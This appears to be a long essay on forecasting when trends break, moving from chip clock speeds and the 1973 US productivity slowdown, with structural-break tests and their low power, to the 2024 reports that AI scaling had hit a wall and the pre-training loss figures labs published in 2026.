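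A nearby limit isn't enough to justify forecasting a break if engineers have a way around it. Chips also ran into a power limit in the 1980s, and switching to CMOS, invented in 1963, removed it. *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)*, a talk at the 2005 Hot Chips conference, could therefore argue that power problems were "neither new nor fundamental" and point out that Moore had already worried about heat in 1965. This was right for transistor counts, since designers could use the extra transistors to add cores. But nobody had a replacement for CMOS that would let clock speeds keep doubling, and anyone in 2001 who forecast 10 GHz chips should have had to name one.

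*Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* argues that a history of false alarms should make us cautious about a new one "without qualitatively better justification". The power calculation had such justification, but most announcements of the end of Moore's law did not. The latest doubt concerns extreme ultraviolet light, which manufacturers use to print the finest features. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider*, reports that engineers at a lithography conference were asking whether it is the last usable wavelength, which would effectively end Moore's law. To forecast a date, they would need to estimate how many more generations manufacturers can get from the wavelengths they already use, and people badly underestimated this in the 1990s.

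## The American productivity slowdown of 1973 and the tests for structural breaks

When growth in American productivity, or output per hour worked, slowed in the 1970s, economists couldn't point to a cause as definite as the physical one cited by engineers who expected clock speeds to stall. Productivity had grown by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, but by about half that in the 1970s. Most accounts date the change to 1973, the year of the first oil shock, but for several years afterwards economists couldn't be sure that anything had changed. Econometricians have since developed tests for structural breaks, and nearly all of them make an unbroken trend the default.

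### What forecasters believed at the time

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates of trend productivity growth that forecasters published at the time. The American president's Council of Economic Advisers put the trend at 2.8% a year in early 1970, 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. The council therefore took more than five years to recognise the full size of the slowdown. Academic economists were no faster. George Perry, for example, was still very optimistic about productivity in 1977.

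The slowdown was hard to detect mainly because the standard deviation of yearly productivity growth is about as large as the shift, so a year of 1.5% growth looks much like an ordinary bad year in a 3% trend.

Forecasters were just as slow to recognize that productivity growth had sped up again in the mid-1990s. The Congressional Budget Office put the trend at 1.2% in 1997, 1.8% in 1999 and 2.7% in 2001. In 1997 the economist Alan Blinder estimated it at 1.1%, the average for the previous 23 years. This was partly because the early data understated growth. In early 1997 official figures showed that productivity had grown by 0.7% in 1996, but two years later statisticians had revised that figure to 2.5%. A forecaster in 1997 who required evidence before abandoning the old trend would have found a slight slowdown in the latest figures.

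### Darby's "statistical myopia"

Some economists denied that there was a slowdown to explain. Darby (1982), in *The U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, called the alarm a case of "statistical myopia". Measured productivity growth had fallen from 2.6% a year in 1948–65 to 2.0% in 1965–73 and 0.9% in 1973–78. Darby thought people were comparing the 1970s with an unusually good period, when the country was still making up for investment missed during the Depression and the war. He proposed using the whole century as the baseline.

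Darby first corrected for changes in the workforce. Official figures count every hour of work equally, but by the 1970s more workers were young and inexperienced. Darby weighted workers by typical pay, counting a man under 25 as 0.515 of an older man and a woman over 24 as 0.565. He added 7% for each extra year of schooling and adjusted for recent immigrants. With these corrections, productivity grew by about 1.6% a year in each of the periods 1900–29, 1929–65 and 1965–78.

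But growth within the last period still fell, from 2.0% before 1973 to 0.9% after. Darby attributed this to President Nixon's price controls of 1971–74. Firms that couldn't raise prices lowered quality instead. Statisticians missed this, so they understated inflation and overstated output, and the error reversed as the controls ended. He estimated that measured productivity in 1973 was 3.43% too high. This made measured growth 0.43 points a year too high over the eight years to 1973 and 0.69 points a year too low over the next five. The corrected rates are 2.0 − 0.43 = 1.57% and 0.9 + 0.69 = 1.59%, so the slowdown disappears.

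Baily and Gordon (1988) pointed out that many sources of measurement error don't help to explain the slowdown, because an error that was equally large before and after 1973 would not affect the change in growth. Darby's argument avoids this problem, since price controls came and went and so could have produced an apparent change. But because the controls were temporary, they can't explain slow growth after 1974. If Darby was right, measured growth should have recovered within a few years, especially as the young workers of the 1970s gained experience. Instead, by Blinder's figures, it averaged 1.1% until 1997. Darby (1992) was still judging postwar growth by the average for the century.

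Darby was right that the choice of baseline matters. Someone who takes 1948–65 as normal will see a much larger break than someone who starts in 1900. But Darby was too confident in an explanation that could be tested against only five years of data after the break.

### An updating rule

Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces the published estimates well. It assumes that each year's growth is the trend plus a one-off shock, and that the trend itself moves by a small random step each year. The best estimate of the trend is then:

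new estimate = old estimate + λ × (this year's growth − old estimate)

The number λ is called the gain. With a gain of 0.115 and an old estimate of 3%, a year of 1% growth lowers the estimate to 2.77%. The right gain depends on φ, the variance of the trend's yearly steps divided by the variance of the one-off shocks:

λ = (φ/2) × (−1 + √(1 + 4/φ))

A gain of 0.115 corresponds to a φ of about 0.015, so the trend's typical step is an eighth the size of a typical shock. A forecaster who thinks trends rarely move should use a smaller gain and treat more of each surprise as noise. The gain therefore expresses the burden of proof as a number, and it comes from a judgement about how much trends usually change.

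If the trend shifts only once, the error in the estimate shrinks by 11.5% each year, apart from noise. After *n* years the forecaster has recognised a share 1 − 0.885ⁿ of the shift, which is 46% after five years, half after about 5.7 years, 71% after ten and 90% after nineteen.

| Estimate made early in | Published estimate | Updating rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.8% (Council) | 2.6% |
| 1974 | 2.4% (Council) | 2.7% |
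| 1977 | 2.1% (Council) | 2.0% |
| 1979 | 1.5% (Council) | 1.7% |
| 1997 | 1.2% (Budget Office) | 1.0% |
| 1999 | 1.8% (Budget Office) | 1.4% |
| 2001 | 2.7% (Budget Office) | 2.2% |

The levels differ partly because the forecasters used different measures of productivity. The rule used only productivity figures available at the time, yet it matched every turning point in a survey of professional forecasters between 1996 and 2004. When Edge and colleagues gave it the final revised figures, the estimate rose through the late 1990s, before most forecasters raised theirs.

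So the forecasters' delay looks like a reasonable response to noisy data. However, half a century of data was not enough to estimate precisely the right gain, which determines how quickly a forecaster gives up an old trend. Edge and colleagues also tried gains of 0.078 and 0.219, at which a forecaster takes 8.5 and 2.8 years respectively to recognise half of a shift. In one earlier study, the 90% confidence interval for the gain included zero, which would mean that the trend never changes.

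### Chow's test for a known date

The updating rule adjusts the estimate gradually and never identifies a break. In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test that gives a yes-or-no answer about whether a break happened at a date chosen in advance.

The first step is to fit one model to the whole record and add up the squared errors, which gives a total *S*. The second is to fit the model separately to the years before and after the date, which gives totals *S*₁ and *S*₂. Two models always fit at least as well as one, so the economist has to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce:

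*F* = [(*S* − *S*₁ − *S*₂)/*k*] / [(*S*₁ + *S*₂)/(*n* − 2*k*)]

Here *n* is the number of observations and *k* is the number of coefficients that may change. If only the average growth rate may change, then *k* = 1, and Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives a critical value of 3.84. In a long record without a break, *F* exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

The null hypothesis is that there was no break, and the economist keeps it unless there is strong evidence against it. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, the economist calls a result "significant" and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%.

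### Why searching for the date raises the critical value

Hardly anyone picked 1973 as the break date before looking at the data. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, argued that this undermined the case for a break in postwar American output. The usual significance levels are valid only if the economist chose the date without consulting the data, but people look at a graph, find where the line seems to bend and test that date. Christiano concluded that the evidence didn't justify rejecting the null hypothesis of no break.

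Any noisy series has some date at which the earlier and later averages differ most. By my calculation, someone who searches the middle 70% of a long series with no break and compares the largest *F* with the 5% cutoff of 3.84 will report a break roughly 40% of the time.

In 1960 Richard Quandt suggested computing the statistic for every possible break date and using the largest, but nobody knew how large it would get by chance. The usual distribution doesn't apply, because if there was no break there is no true date to estimate. Donald Andrews worked out the correct distribution in 1993. For one changing coefficient and a search over the middle 70% of the record, the 5% critical value is 8.85, compared with 3.84 when the date is known. *F* grows with the square of the shift, so a break has to be about one and a half times as large, relative to the noise, to be significant when the date is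 unknown.

*Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data in Stata* (2021) calls critical values of this kind "more 'honest'" than Chow's, because they allow for the date being unknown. That seems right if the economist searched for the date. But an economist who has an independent reason to name a date, such as an oil embargo or a new tax, can fairly use Chow's lower value. A specific cause reduces the evidence needed from the series, as long as nobody looked for the cause after seeing the bend.

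### Several breaks

A test that allows only one break can give misleading results when there are two. Suppose growth averages 3% for 25 years, 1.5% for the next 22 and 3% for the last 8. Splitting this record at the first break compares 3% with an average of 1.9% afterwards. The slowdown then appears to be 1.1 percentage points instead of 1.5, because the later average includes the recovery.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks at unknown dates. For a given number of breaks, they choose the dates that minimize the total squared error. Three breaks can be placed in 200 quarters of data in about 1.3 million ways, but *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) explains that these placements all combine segments from the same set. That set contains at most 20,100 segments, so a computer can fit each one once and then search for the best combination.

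Economists can also find breaks one at a time, by locating the strongest one, splitting the record there and testing each part for further breaks. Casini and Perron warn that this method can fail when the breaks are bends in a trend line.

### A broken trend can look like a random walk

An unnoticed break can also lead economists to misjudge what kind of series they have. In a random walk with drift, the model Farmer and Lafond used for solar costs, every shock has a permanent effect. A series may instead fluctuate around a fixed trend line and return to it after each shock. The standard tests for telling the two apart take the random walk as the null hypothesis.

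Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that unit root tests fail if the series fluctuates around a line that bends once. After the bend, the series moves away from any single straight line and doesn't come back, which is how a random walk behaves. A longer record doesn't solve the problem.

Perron allowed the trend to drop at the 1929 crash and to flatten from 1973. With these changes he rejected the random walk for 11 of 14 long American series and for postwar output. If he was right, the crash and the oil shock were the only two shocks in those series with lasting effects.

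The argument depends on treating both dates as given, but Perron chose them knowing the history. In *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock* (1992), Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews reanalysed his data and estimated the date of the break instead. They found weaker evidence against a random walk than Perron had for many of the series, but stronger evidence against it for several. In *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses*, Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock examined the postwar output of seven rich countries and couldn't reject a random walk for five of them, including the United States.

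The choice of test also determines who bears the burden of proof. Chow's test takes an unbroken trend as the default, so someone who believes in a break has to produce the evidence. The burden moves to those who believe in a stable trend under the tests that Perron criticised, because these take permanent shocks as the default. An economist can fail to reject both defaults with the same data.

### Hansen's GDP example

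In his lectures *Structural Breaks*, Bruce Hansen (2012) tested a forecasting model of American GDP for a break. The model had seven coefficients and used quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest test statistic was 27, just above Andrews's 1% critical value of 26.72, with a p-value of 0.008. By convention, this is strong evidence of a break.

But Andrews's critical values are approximations that become exact only in very long records, so Hansen checked the result with a bootstrap. He kept the explanatory variables fixed, repeatedly simulated GDP data with no break and with errors about as large as the real ones, and recorded the largest test statistic each time. About 10.6% of the simulated records gave a value at least as large as the real one, so the p-value was 0.106 and the break was no longer significant. Hansen warns that the standard approximation rejects the null hypothesis of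 no break far too often in small samples, and fifty years of quarterly data was a small enough sample for this to matter.

The date of the break was even less certain than its existence. The best estimate was the last quarter of 1980. Bai's method gave a 90% confidence interval from spring 1979 to spring 1982. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller's method gave an interval from spring 1981 to spring 2011, which covers thirty years but doesn't contain the best estimate.

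According to Casini and Perron, Bai's intervals are too narrow when breaks are small, while the Elliott–Müller intervals are more reliable but can cover the whole record. Elliott and Müller show in *Pre and Post Break Parameter Inference* (2008) that economists who treat an estimated break date as the true one will be overconfident about growth before and after it, unless the break is large.

Tests for structural breaks can find a break when one is clear. Hansen also tested whether the variance of the model's errors had changed, and the p-value was 0.002 by the standard approximation and below 0.001 by the bootstrap. The variance fell by two thirds around 1983. Even for this break, the Elliott–Müller interval for the date ran from 1980 to 1993.

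### How clear the 1973 break is in hindsight

Even with decades of later data, economists disagree about which productivity breaks happened. In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (2001), Hansen tested output per hour in durable goods manufacturing and found strong evidence of a break in the 1990s but none in the early 1970s.

*The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reached the opposite conclusion. It used seven economic series from 1964 to 2014 to estimate growth in total factor productivity. Its best estimate for a single break was the early 1970s, when trend growth fell from about 0.6% to 0.3% a quarter. The paper treats the strong growth of the late 1990s as a run of good luck. It estimates that American output per person would have been about 45% higher by the time of the study if the trend had not slowed.

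The two studies measure different things, so both could be right. The Australian comparison also shows how modest the statistical evidence for a very large change can be. The data were only about five times as likely under the model with a break as under the model without one. By Bayes' rule, someone who started with a 5% probability of a break would end with about 21%. That person would be wrong to conclude that there was no slowdown, but would need evidence from outside the model to believe there was one.

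The Australian paper also infers from spending and investment that households and firms didn't expect slower growth until the 2000s. By 1979 the Council of Economic Advisers had already cut its growth estimate, so either the public recognized the slowdown much later than professional economists did, or the paper's model is a poor guide to what people believed.

### Why the tests are weakest for recent years

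Forecasters mostly want to know whether the trend has just changed, but the standard search for a break excludes the last 15% of the record, or nine years of a sixty-year record. Closer to the end, there are too few later observations to compare with the earlier ones, and the critical values become unreliable. Analysts who ran break tests on AI data in 2026 had the same problem.

In *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, van Norden (2010) measured how often tests for structural breaks give false alarms when they search close to the ends of the sample. He simulated 55 years of monthly data with no break and searched to within 5% of each end, as Hansen had in 2001. A test meant to give false alarms 1% of the time gave them 2.3% of the time. Hansen's result was still significant at the 1% level, though its p-value rose from 0.16% to 0.97%.

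The deeper problem is power, the chance that a test detects a break that really happened. Suppose that there are 25 years of data before the break, that the shift equals the standard deviation of yearly growth, σ, and that yearly shocks are independent. After *n* more years, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

σ × √(1/25 + 1/*n*)

With a known date and a two-sided 5% test, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of this, the true shift has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, because the extra 0.84 puts 80% of results above the threshold. Setting σ equal to 2.80 standard errors gives 1/*n* = 1/2.80² − 1/25 = 0.0876, so *n* is 11.4 and it takes 11 to 12 years.

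These numbers are close to those in the American case. The postwar productivity figures start 25 years before 1973, and the shift was about one standard deviation. Even an economist who knew the date of the break would have had to wait until 1984 or 1985 for an 80% chance of a significant result, so the Council was right not to wait for one.

| Years since the break | Chance of detection, known date | Chance of detection, searched date |
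|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | too recent to test |
| 5 | 53% | 18% |
| 10 | 76% | 38% |
| 20 | 92% | 64% |

The last column gives the chance that the statistic at the true date exceeds 8.85. This slightly understates the chance of detecting a break, since the statistic at a neighbouring date might exceed the threshold instead. On this basis, an 80% chance of detection takes about 35 years, but American productivity growth changed again after about 22.

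In 2003, Andrews published a test for breaks near the end of a data series. It checks whether a model's latest errors are unusually large compared with its errors over earlier periods of the same length. Van Norden simulated the test for Canada, where productivity grew by about 1.4% a year. If that growth rate doubled, the test had an even chance of detecting the change after about six quarters. If the rate rose by half, which would still matter a great deal to a finance ministry, reaching the same chance took about five years. Both figures assume that the economist tests the right date.

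Revisions to the data add a further delay. Van Norden repeated the test on the Canadian figures as Statistics Canada had published them each quarter. Evidence of a change in 1999 disappeared after a revision in May 2002. He also describes a Federal Reserve Bank of New York model that estimated the probability that American productivity had been in a low-growth state in early 2006. The estimate was well under 10% in September 2006, well over 95% by December 2008, and below 60% fifteen months later.

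### "No significant break" is weak evidence of continuation

Suppose an economist tests for a break at a known date, five years after that date, and finds no significant break. If real breaks shift the trend by one standard deviation, the test misses 47% of them, and it finds no break in 95% of unbroken records. The result is therefore only about twice as probable if the trend is intact as it is if the trend broke, so someone who had put the chance of a break at 25% should lower it to 14%. If the economist had to search for the date, the test misses 82% of real breaks, and the probability falls only to 22%.

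A significant result is more informative, because when the date is known, it is about eleven times as probable after a break of that size as without one. Tests on short records can therefore give good evidence for a break but very little against one.

The test favors continuity because economists conventionally take "no change" as the null hypothesis. Suppose growth averaged 3% a year for 25 years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and then 1.8% over the next five. The measured fall is 1.2 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 0.2 points to a fall of 2.6. An economist can't reject the null hypothesis that growth is unchanged. But someone whose null hypothesis was that growth had halved couldn't reject that either, because a fall of 1.5 points is also inside the interval. With these data, whoever chooses the null can say that the other side has failed to prove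 its case.

The data in this example favour the halving. A measured fall of 1.2 points is about three and a half times as probable if growth has fallen by 1.5 points as it would be if growth hadn't changed. A forecaster should combine that ratio with a base rate for breaks, even though the p-value is above 5%.

There can be good reasons to protect the claim that nothing has changed. A journal that published every apparent bend would publish many false ones, and a 5% limit keeps that number down. But this limit is a policy about errors and doesn't show that trends usually continue. In one version of the largest-statistic test, the economist also assumes no break when estimating the noise, so a large break makes the data look noisier. Casini and Perron report simulations in which the chance of detecting a break can fall to zero as the break gets larger.

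### Forecasting after a break

A forecaster who suspects a recent break still has to decide how much of the earlier data to use. Hansen tells students that there is "no good theory" for this decision and many conflicting recommendations. He singles out Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann's 2007 finding that the best forecast after a single break uses all the data since the break and some from before it. The older data bias the estimate towards the old trend but also average out some of the noise.

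Suppose three years have passed since the break. If the forecaster averages those three years with *m* years from before it, and the shift is *d* standard deviations, the expected squared error in the estimated trend, in units of σ², is

*d*² × (*m*/(*m* + 3))² + 1/(*m* + 3)

The first term is the bias and the second is the noise.

| Data used | Shift of one standard deviation | Shift of half a standard deviation |
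|---|---|---|
| The 3 new years only | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Best mixture | 0.31 (1 old year) | 0.22 (6 old years) |
| All 28 years | 0.83 | 0.24 |

After the larger shift, a forecaster who uses the whole record does badly, and one who discards everything before the break does almost as well as possible. After the smaller shift, using the whole record is better than using only the three years of data since the break. A forecaster can therefore be sure that a trend has broken and still be right to forecast mostly from the old one for a while.

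The best mixture is hard to find because the forecaster doesn't know the size or date of the shift. Hansen reads Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations as showing little gain from complicated procedures. He recommends testing for a break and, if there is evidence of one, splitting the record at its estimated date. He also recommends using economic judgement.

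## The reports of late 2024 that AI scaling had hit a wall

In November 2024, journalists reported a slowdown in AI after a handful of disappointing training runs, whereas the Council of Economic Advisers had needed more than five years to recognise the full slowdown in productivity. Language models are first pre-trained, which means they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Their average prediction error is called the loss. A 2020 paper found that the loss falls predictably as the model and its training data grow, a trend called scaling. The "Chinchilla" paper of 2022 added that a developer with four times as much computing power should double both the size of the model and the amount of data. As *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* points out, neither paper established whether the pattern would hold at larger scales.

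The loss falls as a power of compute, so each further improvement requires multiplying the compute. If the exponent is 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and a hundred times lowers it by 21%. Companies had kept the trend going by spending more. *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff as saying that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase in compute. In 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, estimated that training a leading model cost $100 million and expected the cost to reach $100 billion within a few years.

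### Who reported a slowdown, and how the laboratories answered

The Information first reported that OpenAI's GPT models were improving more slowly and that the company was changing its strategy. Bloomberg then reported problems at three companies. OpenAI had finished a first round of training on a model called Orion, which did poorly on coding questions it hadn't trained on. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost seemed to justify. These accounts came from anonymous sources.

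Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and early champion of scaling, said openly in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. By then he had left OpenAI to start a company working on an alternative. The investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", according to Fortune (2025). Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, went further, judging that the era of exponential AI growth "may be coming to an end".

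OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on 14 November with a post that read, in full, "there is no wall" (O'Toole 2024, *AI Quotation of the Year*). An Anthropic spokesperson told TIME that the company had seen no "deviations from scaling laws". Amodei was more careful, calling the laws "empirical regularities" and saying he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain, which is a sensible way to treat a default assumption.

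In much of the dispute, the two sides were talking about different trends. Sutskever meant pre-training and Altman meant AI as a whole, so they could both be right. A speaker at a conference that month, quoted in Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*, said that training on masses of internet data "seems to have genuinely hit a wall" but that AI progress had not.

It also wasn't clear that Orion was below the trend. Insiders complained that it improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. But if a full step in the series means a hundred times the compute, a model with ten times the compute is only half a step, and the scaling law predicts a smaller gain. Showing that the law had failed would have required comparing Orion's loss with the forecast, and the press reports included no such comparison.

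### Reasoning models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI had already previewed its next method in September 2024 with o1. The model was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It works through a long chain of reasoning before it replies, so it uses more compute on each question. Hu and Tong quote OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds a hand improved it as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

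Poker is an extreme case, but language models also gained a lot. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Most of that difference came from something other than better pre-training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

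OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was expensive, and smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics and coding, so many people took it as confirmation that scaling had hit a wall. This was not a fair test of pre-training, because the smaller models had been trained to reason with reinforcement learning and GPT-4.5 had not. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* argued at the time that companies would return to pre-training because reinforcement learning works better on models with more of it.

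GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and disappointed people who had expected a leap like the one to GPT-4. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put its effort into reinforcement learning, so GPT-5 was not a test of what a much larger pre-training run would achieve.

### What the laboratories published in 2026

For two years outsiders had to argue about pre-training without seeing the loss. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Raschka (2026) explains the measure, log-perplexity, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the tokens in a test text. Reversing the logarithm turns this average into a typical probability for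 the correct token.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The last figure comes from 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). Over the years these figures cover, chatbots went from writing passable essays to solving open problems in mathematics, even though the differences between the figures look small.

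Sutskever was largely right about OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss was about as low as that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. So the large training run, though widely seen as a disappointment, did improve prediction.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Anyone who concluded in 2024 that pre-training was finished had mistaken a slow period for a permanent limit.

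The speed-up may have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. The company's president described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied its backlog of ideas and used chips it already had. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat".

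Calling the catch-up explanation the null hypothesis doesn't make it more probable, but it does imply that the loss should soon fall more slowly. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 around February 2027 at the new, faster rate and in spring 2028 at the old one.

Anthropic's figures are weak evidence against an explanation that applies only to OpenAI. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve includes three unreleased models, and the newest, from November, has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Anthropic's best released model. Each company uses its own test data and units, though, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared (Faisal,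 *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026).

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve in OpenAI's data is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The company also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could shift the scores. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely, because it would have to be large to hide a plateau, given that models kept getting better at other tasks over the same months.

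### Whether a change of method breaks the trend

A forecaster who predicted in November 2024 that OpenAI's pre-training loss would keep falling at its earlier pace would have been wrong for more than a year, but would have been right throughout that time to predict that the best models would keep getting more capable. Whether the trend broke therefore depends on whether the forecast was about the method, pre-training, or the result, capability. The same distinction mattered for computer chips when clock speeds stalled and transistor counts kept growing.

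People who expect steady progress often say that every method follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off. They explain steady overall progress as a stack of these curves, with each new method taking off as the last one flattens. On this view, a slowdown in pre-training does not show that overall progress will slow, because some method is always slowing. Forecasters can usually name only the methods they already know. In 2023, few people outside the laboratories would have listed reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning as a way to keep AI progress going.

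One objection is that nothing guarantees the next method will arrive before the current one runs out. Suppose each method lasts four years, and usable successors arrive at random, on average once every three years. The chance that at least one arrives in time is 1 − e^(−4/3), or about 74%, and the chance of three successful handovers in a row is about 40%. Someone who had watched two handovers go smoothly might feel very safe, but the chance of a gap at the next would still be about one in four.

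Sceptics cite the "AI winters" of the 1970s and of the late 1980s and 1990s, when funding and interest collapsed. But performance can keep improving during such a period. The chess ratings that AI Impacts collected rose evenly through the second winter.

The example is also too pessimistic in assuming that new methods arrive at random. Companies look harder for a new method when the old one disappoints, and they can develop several at once. OpenAI had released o1 two months before the press reported a wall. This is a good reason to expect fewer gaps than chance would produce, at least while the companies have money and staff to keep looking, though some gaps could still occur. The change to reasoning models is also only one case.

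Reinforcement learning also grew unusually fast because it started small. If a company spends 1% as much compute on it as on pre-training and increases that tenfold each year, the two are equal after two years. Further tenfold increases would soon multiply the company's whole budget. Epoch AI made this argument in 2025 and concluded that such growth couldn't last much more than another year. It expected companies to return to larger training runs, with GPT-6 probably using more compute than GPT-4.5. The return of pre-training gains in 2026 fits that forecast, although better algorithms could also have produced them.

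### The argument from inputs

Instead of extending a curve, a forecaster can ask how long companies can keep increasing what they put into it. If an input grows by a factor *g* each year, the time until it reaches a limit is

years left = log(limit/present level)/log(*g*)

Money is one limit on scaling. If a leading model cost $100 million in 2024 and the cost triples every year, it will reach $100 billion around 2030 and pass the yearly output of the whole world, a little over $100 trillion, around 2037. The exact limit hardly matters, because raising it from $100 billion to $1 trillion would allow only about two more years of growth. The 2001 warning about chip power was so strong for the same reason.

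Data looked like a nearer limit. In June 2024, researchers estimated that AI companies would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032, according to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI faces diminishing returns with latest AI model*. According to the reports that November, some of Orion's problems came from a shortage of good data, and text written by other models had not made up for it. The forecast period has now begun, and pre-training losses are falling faster than before.

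One reason may be that companies can improve their data without finding more of it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of yearly model designs and public data collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If those gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold, nearly doubling every year. The largest models tested were tiny by commercial standards, so the split between data and design may differ at the frontier.

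Electricity is harder to work around, because every large data centre needs a site and a power supply, and both take years to arrange. Hu and Tong reported in 2024 that power shortages were already hindering training runs. In 2026 companies also ran into local opposition to new data centres.

Such opposition can delay a project or move it to another county, state or country, which takes time and money but doesn't cap the total built. It would become a limit if enough places refused at once, or if a national government joined in. Power seems more likely than money or data to hold companies back first, since they can raise money much faster than they can connect a new site to the grid. But nobody can predict from scattered local opposition when companies will reach a limit.

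### What slower inputs would do to progress

Even a correct forecast about inputs isn't enough to predict progress, because what a company gets out of its compute also depends on how efficiently it uses it. Suppose compute quadruples each year and efficiency doubles, so "effective compute" grows eightfold, or three doublings a year. If compute stops growing but efficiency keeps doubling, one doubling a year remains, and progress by this measure slows to a third of its old rate.

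Recent disclosures suggest that efficiency matters even more than this. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he credited many recent gains to better algorithms. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023, so these Claude models used less than five times as much. Someone in 2023 who knew this and equated compute with progress would have predicted something close to a stall.

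The claim covers most of the models, but the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest and strongest ones may have used more. Smaller companies have also found ways to train with much less compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute.

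Efficiency gains could slow if growth in compute does, because researchers need chips to test ideas. They could also speed up as AI takes over more of the research, which is what McCandlish expects. Forecasters who predict a slowdown from inputs need to say which effect will be larger, but few of them do so.

The argument from inputs meets the burden of proof only for the claim that spending on training can't keep tripling far into the 2030s. It is good evidence for a slowdown in AI capabilities from about 2030, when money would run short on these assumptions, and a shortage of power could bring that forward by a few years. It is weak evidence for a slowdown in 2027, and it doesn't support a halt at any particular date. Anyone predicting a wall next year needs evidence closer to Otellini's 150 watts, such as a company that has the chips and the power but gets no lower loss from a larger run.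 The November 2024 reports contained a hint of this, and OpenAI's data from the next two years partly confirmed it before the trend recovered.

The companies may also slow down on purpose, which cannot be predicted from calculations about power or money. Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree on limits to pre-training loss and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects that pre-training loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica explains that a cap on pre-training alone would give laboratories a reason to get more from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did after 2024.

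## Two readings of the same AI capability data in 2026: plateau and acceleration

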